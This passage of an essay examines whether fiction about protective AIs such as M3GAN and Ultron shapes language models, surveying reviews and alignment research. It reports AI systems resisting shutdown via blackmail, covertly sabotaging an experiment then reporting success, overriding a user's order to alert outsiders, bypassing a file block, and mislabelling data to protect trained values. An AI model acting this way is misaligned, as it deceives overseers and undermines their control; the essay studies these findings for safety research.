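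Reviews and fan pages that joke about the plot still keep its formula, because the jokes depend on it. Rife describes a boss rushing the doll through testing on one child, then asks whether that could possibly go wrong. AwardsWatch's critic has Gemma, in effect, ask whether the doll took her literally. The Irish Times' critic writes that everything goes fine and nobody gets their face chewed off, then admits to joking. On TV Tropes, the entry about Gemma's careless order ends with "What could possibly go wrong with that?" Phil de Semlyen of Time Out wonders how great it would be to buy a child a self-aware companion, then answers that it would obviously be terrible.

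These are all the same joke, and it works only if readers already know how a story about a robot guardian ends. Looper's *M3GAN Review* comes close to saying so, calling stories about AI overtaking humanity "already exhausted" by the time real technology caught up. AwardsWatch's critic tells readers they have seen this before. The less critics need to explain why the guardian turns lethal, the more their reviews consist of "built to protect, then kills" and a punchline.

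Some critics take the reasons for M3GAN's violence seriously. The reviewer in Strange Horizons thinks the film is strongest on how its human characters treat technology and each other, and pays attention to Gemma's neglect of Cady. The Conversation's reviewer calls M3GAN "above all, protector" and then describes it setting out to become sole guardian, so the review at least mentions its mandate and its turn close together. A model would find both serious reviews and reviews about silliness in a large collection of web pages, though the second kind is probably more common for *M3GAN*. Critics wrote nothing comparable about silliness in *I Am Mother*, which has few jokes.

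### From single films to a rule about AI

Unlike a review, a trope page sorts the parts of a film under named storytelling conventions. On TV Tropes, fans have listed both *Age of Ultron* and *M3GAN* under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot".

The two entries are structured almost identically. Stark creates Ultron to help the Avengers, and "despite" this it decides to use force. M3GAN is designed to learn and adapt to be a better companion, but "unfortunately" it learns about death and applies this to protecting Cady. The second entry contains a real explanation, since M3GAN has learned a new way to pursue a poorly limited goal. But its heading already explains the outcome in general terms, with a claim about AI rather than about dolls or careless orders.

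The entries under TV Tropes' crapshoot heading are a list of failures, although a crapshoot is a game of dice and the name, taken literally, means that an AI may turn out well or badly. *Age of Ultron* has at least four named AIs. Ultron tries to end the human race, while J.A.R.V.I.S., Vision and FRIDAY, the program that takes over running Stark's armour, all help people. None of these three is listed there as a good result. TV Tropes discusses J.A.R.V.I.S. and FRIDAY under headings such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Back from the Dead", and Vision appears under the crapshoot heading only as somebody who comments on Ultron.

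The wiki's contributors collect examples of a convention, so they reasonably leave out stories in which the AI behaves. This means their list can't show how often AI goes wrong even in fiction, though the name suggests that it does.

Theme Ontology's labels are more solemn, but the result is similar. The site lists 27 themes for *Age of Ultron*, with nine major ones including "AI risk to civilization" and "the dangers of unfettered scientific advancement". Four of the nine explanations call Ultron malevolent, and only one says that Stark built it to defend the Earth. The label about scientific advancement also makes the problem sound like a lack of restraint in research as a whole, but Stark's particular mistakes were hiding the project and leaving it running while he got ready for a party.

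Reviewers also generalise by comparing machines. The Irish Times' critic calls M3GAN a close relative of HAL and of the "psychotic robot" in *Demon Seed* (1977). Walsh adds the Terminator and Ava, the android in *Ex Machina* (2014). These comparisons help readers choose a film, but none of the machines M3GAN is compared to kills because somebody asked it to keep a person safe. The comparisons group the guardian plot with other stories about AI turning on people, which don't share its element of protection.

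### The names as shorthand

Reviewers mostly mention real technology to explain the doll. Crooked Marquee's critic begins with the hours people spend with their devices and calls M3GAN more responsive than Siri. The Irish Times' critic compares Cady's attachment to an adult's inability to put down a phone. David Day, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, thinks of children parked in front of YouTube. Readers in January 2023 knew these products well, but few yet knew the doll except from the trailer.

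Once a character is famous, writers can use the film to discuss the technology, as Godwin does with Ultron and as Williams, Kearns and Owens do with M3GAN. Both pieces include enough of the plot for readers to check whether the comparison fits.

A news headline has no room for the plot. If a reporter called a talking toy "a real-life M3GAN" because it had said something alarming to a child, readers would understand that the toy is creepy and perhaps dangerous. They wouldn't learn whether anybody had told it to protect the child, whether it had judged someone to be a threat, or whether its maker could switch it off. A toy that repeats something unpleasant from its training text has little in common with M3GAN, who takes an order to protect a child too far.

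The names are worse than a short synopsis in one way, because they are ambiguous. "Ultron" could mean Stark's peace program or the robot from the comics, which nobody asked to protect anyone. "M3GAN" could mean the killer, the dancer or the reformed doll of the sequel. Dolby's 13-word synopsis mentions a peacekeeping program, so a reader who had never seen the film could guess that somebody meant well.

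It is unclear how often reporters use either name for real systems. Finding out would mean reading the articles and separating those that explain the comparison from those that only use the name. "Skynet" would make a sensible benchmark, since writers have been able to use it for nearly four decades longer than *M3GAN*.

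## Whether such text changes how a language model behaves

Worries about stories like *M3GAN* tend to combine three claims about a language model trained on text about them. The first is that the model knows the plot, which is presumably true if it has read a few hundred reviews. The second is that it predicts violence when it reads about a new AI with somebody to protect. The third, which is much stronger than the first, is that the model itself turns on people, as far as it can, when somebody gives it a protective task.

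Language models clearly know the film's plot, and that knowledge is harmless by itself, since everyone who has seen the film has it too. But a language model's expectations are harder to separate from its actions than a person's are. A model that has only been pretrained just predicts text. If it expects the AI in a story to cheat, and someone tells it that it is that AI, it will cheat because that is what it predicts. Post-training is supposed to weaken this link by giving the model a character of its own, so the effect of such text depends largely on how much of the old expectation remains afterwards.

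Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing AI as dangerous makes models trained on it behave that way. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that misbehaviour in AI models often closely matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been good, researchers may look mainly for what they have read about, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

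### Four models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more of higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining.

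The four models differed in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly mentions of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000. The blocklist removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, presumably including text about Ultron. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other AI systems, that made up about one per cent of the total. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action, and in the other they chose the aligned one. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters, as well as passages of science fiction and film plot summaries.

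The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own goals. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none, to test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

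| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, and the model that read extra stories about treacherous machines scored close to that on average. Its score rose by six points on the questions that its documents were written for and didn't change on the rest. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, and their error bars cover only different phrasings of the questions, so the six-point gap may be partly due to luck.

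The documents about well-behaved AIs had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI also helped, and this is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI leads models to expect AIs to behave badly. But the filter removed safety research and news as well as fiction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from excluding stories about evil robots.

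The amount of text matters too. The misaligned documents made up about 1% of the training text, whereas text about the three films would make up one part in 285,000 on the rough estimate given earlier, a share nearly 3,000 times smaller. The synthetic documents were also all about misaligned AI, unlike many reviews of *M3GAN*.

Tice and colleagues describe their questions as testing how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, so these scores measure expectation in a model not yet trained as an assistant. To get closer to measuring conduct, they put all four models through the same post-training, which included many examples of safe answers. Even after this training, when a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on aligned documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

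The harm from bad stories mostly disappeared after post-training. The model trained on extra misaligned documents then chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to find and remove that behaviour. However, some models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining still behaved worse after post-training. Text about a film released long before a model's training would be spread through its corpus, so the first result seems more relevant here.

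The topics the researchers list include deception, flattery, seeking power and underperforming on purpose, but not violence in the name of protection. A score for general treachery may be of little help in predicting how a model will act when ordered to keep a child safe.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same kind of document on a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach all three to reason about mathematics, programming and questions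 with checkable solutions. They left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

On Tice's own questions, the model trained on good stories did best and the one trained on bad stories did worst, as expected. All three models did much better than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The researchers then used tests that looked less like the documents. Seven were chat tests, which measured, among other things, deception, willingness to remove safety checks, and whether the model would blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The models trained on good and bad stories scored about the same on five of these. The model trained on good stories behaved better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad stories behaved better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched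 or beat the model trained on no extra text on every chat test. In tests where the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents changed the model's answers to quiz questions about what an AI would do, but had little consistent effect on what it did elsewhere. The oddest finding is that a model trained on stories about bad machines behaved no worse than one trained without them, and sometimes better. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation. They suggest that training on any text about misaligned AI, whether it ends well or badly, may make this kind of failure more noticeable to the model, which then learns faster from later training.

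The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents. The effect disappeared on agent tests, but Tice's models were too weak to take those. OpenAI's researchers point out that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that they added the documents only in midtraining, and that the models might be learning to spot tests rather than to behave better. The models had no safety training, which makes the comparison clean but makes them unlike a product on sale.

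*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a clue to why the effect of such text can be so fragile. The researchers invented a world in which an AI sends out trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules, even when this costs more, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on a small set of examples, using 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a large model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

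The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model's compliance with the charter fell to 13 per cent, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about as much as before.

That result makes it less likely that text about M3GAN could withstand a company's post-training. But it also weakens the hope that good stories alone can make a model behave well, since a few examples that rewarded the wrong thing undid their effect. The charter had even less influence when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples. In some of those runs, the model quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the money anyway.

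### Anthropic's account of blackmail

The best-known claim that fiction has affected a real assistant comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In a 2025 test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

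One of these models reasoned much as M3GAN does. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and it wrote that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". It treated its own removal as a threat to that goal and acted against the person who stood in its way. But the test's designers wrote the goal, the threat and the affair into the scenario, so a model could reach the same conclusion without having read any fiction. A science-fiction writer makes this objection in a comment under Transformer's article. He argues that instrumental convergence, which also fits M3GAN, would make real machines resist being switched off as readily as those in novels.

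*Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, attributes such behaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded it or to some other part of training that generalised badly. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when Claude worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. On this view, Claude took the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The researchers write that it "most likely" got these expectations from science fiction.

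In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still behaved badly quite often under its own name. The model seems to predict worse behavior from AIs in general than from the character it was trained to play, and this comparison is unusually direct evidence about those predictions.

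The researchers also tried to replace the expectation by training on model-written stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was designed to reduce blackmail specifically, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

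These results support the claim that good stories help. They are much weaker evidence about where the trouble came from, because a model might improve on reading about decent AI agents even if it had never read about wicked ones. Training without fiction worked at least as well. In one dataset, Claude advises human users who face ethical dilemmas, and training on 3 million tokens of this cut misbehaviour on a group of three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Claude may have lacked practice in ethical reasoning rather than better fictional role models.

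To show that evil-AI fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to pretrain the model again without that fiction and find that it blackmails less often. That would be very expensive. Tice's filtered model is the closest existing test, but it is far smaller than Claude, and the filter removed every kind of writing about AI, not just fiction.

The claim also changed in press coverage. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That text could include forum arguments, news and research on AI safety. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), narrows it to fiction and omits "most likely".

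There is some evidence that text about AI misbehaving can change a model's behavior. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic needed extra training to remove the behavior. But the transcripts were realistic records of an earlier Claude model, which resembles Claude 4 much more closely than a robot doll does.

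### Which characters a model copies

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the aims of the protective machine in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first Terminator film, the model instead adopted the aims of that film's hostile machine. The fine-tuning had not included those aims, so the model must have drawn them from what it already knew about the films.

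This is the clearest case of a model acting out a film's plot, but the model had first been fine-tuned to play the character. An assistant that has only learned about *The Terminator* has had no such fine-tuning. The model in the experiment also switched from one character to another, whereas M3GAN is a single character whose protectiveness leads to the killing.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to that pattern, though its characters are human. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is kind and competent until the other person insults them, then slips harmful suggestions into friendly-sounding advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations where the user became rude, compared with 0.9 per cent after training on harmless stories alone. It never did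 so with polite users. The tests covered subjects that hadn't appeared in the stories, such as medicine and home safety.

A guardian plot is roughly the story of a helper that is pleasant until something sets it off. The researchers also found that a model copies most from characters who resemble it. They trained models on stories about two kinds of character, each with a harmless quirk that would show which kind the model had copied. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees, and dismissive ones about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive one's about 10 per cent. Sarcastic characters also had less influence than helpful, polite ones.

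If this carries over to films, the amount written about each one is a poor guide to its influence. Ultron is sarcastic and hostile from its first evening, while Mother and M3GAN are patient, polite and eager to teach, much like an assistant, until they kill. Anyone looking for effects might therefore do better to start with *I Am Mother*, even though little has been written about it, but this is a guess based on experiments with bees and crows.

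Other results in *Story Imprinting* suggest that films about AI may not have a special influence. In early trials, the assistant didn't copy AI characters significantly more than human ones, so a film about a possessive human nanny might affect a model as much as *M3GAN*. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who identified the documents that most influenced a model's answers. When the assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was a story about a person struggling to survive in a desert. If ordinary survival stories can teach a model to resist shutdown, removing evil robots from its training data wouldn't make that data safe.

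The stories were, however, far more concentrated than they would be in real training. Some simple quirks survived when ordinary conversations were mixed in, but diluting the stories with text closer to pretraining data made the difference between characters much weaker.

### The objection that one more story hardly counts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an AI deceives its makers, and people have accused the project of helping to bring that future about. Tice and colleagues built some of their test questions from the scenario. The project answers the accusation in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

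Its main argument is that pretraining has only a minor influence on what a finished model values. Claude 4, the current version when the project was writing, didn't behave like the Terminator. It seemed to share its company's interest in altruism and animal rights, which few people on the internet and hardly any fictional robots have. The project also expects reinforcement learning on hard tasks to matter more and more, and thinks that its dangers are different. It mentions an agent on Replit, a programming service, that was told not to edit a certain file. The agent edited it anyway, looked for ways around the block when Replit shut it out, and then tried to persuade users to make the change. An agent with a strong enough drive to finish a task can behave this way without having read about HAL.

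The project discusses the experiment that seems to count most against it, in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get its rewards. The model cheated more, but fairly simple further training removed most of the effect. The project concludes that the prophecy fulfils itself only if it is very prominent and the model gets little training against it afterwards.

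The best reply is a reader's comment under the post, which says that post-training governs the situations it covers and that outside them a model may fall back on characters from its reading. Anthropic later explained the blackmail in much the same way. So one could accept that post-training usually overrides what a model has read and still worry about an assistant in a situation that no trainer foresaw. Such situations might not be rare for a guardian with tools and a vulnerable person in its care. OpenAI's results favour the project, since OpenAI's models had no safety training to protect them from the bad stories.

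The project's more practical point is that any new story is "a drop in the ocean", because there are already thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people. This is hard to dispute for a single film, but it is a weaker defence of the plot, because *Colossus*, VIKI and Ultron, the trope pages and the jokes in reviews all repeat some version of it, and their effects add up. Good-AI stories don't necessarily offset the bad ones either. In Tice's experiment, the ordinary text included both kinds, and the model trained on it did worse than the one whose training text had almost nothing about AI.

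The share of training text that a subject takes up could also be a misleading guide to its influence. Work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in training text to give a model a hidden habit, suggests that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, so a tiny share can be enough. But those planted documents all repeat one signal and one response, while writing about the three films is far less uniform.

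If the effect is real, AI Futures Project would want developers to clean their data rather than ask people to stop writing. It would even be somewhat pleased, because the same effect would let good stories improve a model. That was a debating point when the project made it, but Tice's and Anthropic's experiments with aligned documents have since given it some support.

### Whether it helps that the story condemns the machine

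Most people who write about M3GAN disapprove of the doll's murders, but the way pretraining works gives only limited reason to hope that a model learns this disapproval along with the plot. Training on a sentence that says the doll's monstrous idea of care leads it to kill Celia makes the model more likely to describe such a doll as monstrous, and also more likely to predict that such a doll kills. The model will condemn M3GAN when asked for an opinion, but when it continues a story about a new robot nanny, it will still have learned that robot nannies kill.

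None of these experiments compares the same story with and without condemnation, so the evidence is indirect. Tice's aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, with reasons. These documents worked far better than removing AI text altogether, which suggests that reading about the temptation does no harm if the character resists it. The machines in the three films mostly give in, whether or not they suffer for it, with Vision as the main exception.

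A model seems to learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of the behaviour alone. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples in which an assistant didn't take the unethical shortcut, misbehaviour fell from 22 per cent to 15. When the assistant also explained its values, it fell to about 3 per cent. By that standard, the scene in *Terminator 2* in which John forbids killing but can't say why is a poor lesson, even though the machine obeys. Tess and Lydia's explanations of what is wrong with M3GAN, given before anybody dies, may be more useful to a model than the doll's destruction.

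Developers could supply the disapproval themselves. Transformer describes a proposal to label stories about AI as good or bad during pretraining, so that the model learns to recognise and avoid the bad kind, even in unlabelled stories. A hostile review is a natural label, but an unreliable one. Many critics who reviewed *M3GAN* were delighted by the doll, and subtitle files contain no reviews.

### Agents that step in for others

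The closest thing to guardian conduct in current systems is an agent that takes a drastic step on somebody's behalf without permission. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found several cases by running models from six companies through simulated jobs, with no real people affected, and searching hard for misbehavior.

In one simulation, Marcus, a founder shutting down his company, had quietly paid himself $35,000 and wanted help writing to his investors. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him hide the payment. In one run, it told his lawyer instead. Although Marcus had ordered it to stop, it later wrote to the investors while he was away and warned them not to rely on his figures. In another simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was in charge of an experiment that it believed would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent. It secretly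 replaced a file so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, decided that the company was misreporting a safety result. Its emails to outsiders failed, so it gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and drafted the message that she posted.

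These agents made their own judgement about a threat and escaped control to some extent, as in the films. But nobody had told them to protect the investors, the other model or the public, so they also gave themselves that job. They didn't hurt anyone physically. In the case of Marcus, the model was right about the danger, which M3GAN rarely is after the first two deaths. Its response was still wrong by its maker's rules, which tell models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. The model should have refused to go on helping.

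Lynch and colleagues don't trace these cases to fiction, and their grading experiments suggest another source. They asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and told them that the correct label would train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. It was apparently defending behaviour that it valued, and companies try to teach values in post-training. An agent that goes too far to protect others may be applying that training too strictly rather than imitating a film.

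The rates need careful interpretation because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and ran each only 20 times per model. No model leaked confidential information to outsiders in more than 3 of 20 runs. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspicion.

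### A test for these three films

No published experiment isolates the effect of text about *M3GAN*, *I Am Mother* or *Age of Ultron* on a language model. The obvious design would train one model on a corpus that includes this text and another on the same corpus without it, then compare them. Because the text is such a small share of the corpus, the experiment would almost certainly find no difference, and that result would show only that the text doesn't matter in the amount normally present.

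A better design would raise the share of such text in steps, say to a thousandth and then a hundredth of the corpus, and compare real text about the films with a rewritten version. The rewriting would keep the length, style and characters of every synopsis, review and subtitle file and change only what the machine does. M3GAN would report the dog to the authorities, and Mother would leave the surface alone and wait. Any difference between models trained on the two versions would then come from the plot. A third set, in which the machines kill out of plain hatred, would show whether the protective motive matters. Half of the texts in each set could condemn the machine and half describe it neutrally, to test whether condemnation helps.

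Researchers would have to test the three claims separately. A quiz would check whether the model can recall the plots. To test expectation, the model could continue stories about unfamiliar AIs that have just been ordered to protect someone, and judges who didn't know which text the model had been given would count how often somebody gets hurt. To test conduct, the model would run simulated jobs with realistic tools and an opportunity to override people. Some jobs would give it someone to protect, such as a child online or patients on a ward, and others would be ordinary office work.

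The relevant measure is how much more often a model oversteps in protective jobs than in ordinary ones. For example, a model trained on the real text might overstep in 12 per cent of protective jobs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, while one trained on the rewritten text might do so in 8 and 5 per cent. The gap would be 7 points for the first model and 3 for the second, so the plot would account for 4 points. If misconduct rose equally in both kinds of job, the films would have taught the model that AIs are bad in general, which is a different finding.

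Twenty runs per model would be far too few. Researchers would need about 2,200 runs per model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 5 per cent rate from a 7 per cent rate. They would also need several training runs per condition, because two models trained on identical text can differ by chance. Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, so three training runs for each of five conditions would take 300,000 hours. Researchers would also need to repeat all the measurements after safety training and again after reinforcement learning, and check how often the model identifies the scenario as a possible test.

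Adding the text to an existing open model during midtraining would cost far less. But that model's earlier training data would already have included text about Skynet and probably Ultron, so both versions would have been exposed to the plot from the start. Invented films with invented titles would avoid part of this problem, as the trading ships did for Baines and colleagues, but would test the guardian plot in general instead of these films.
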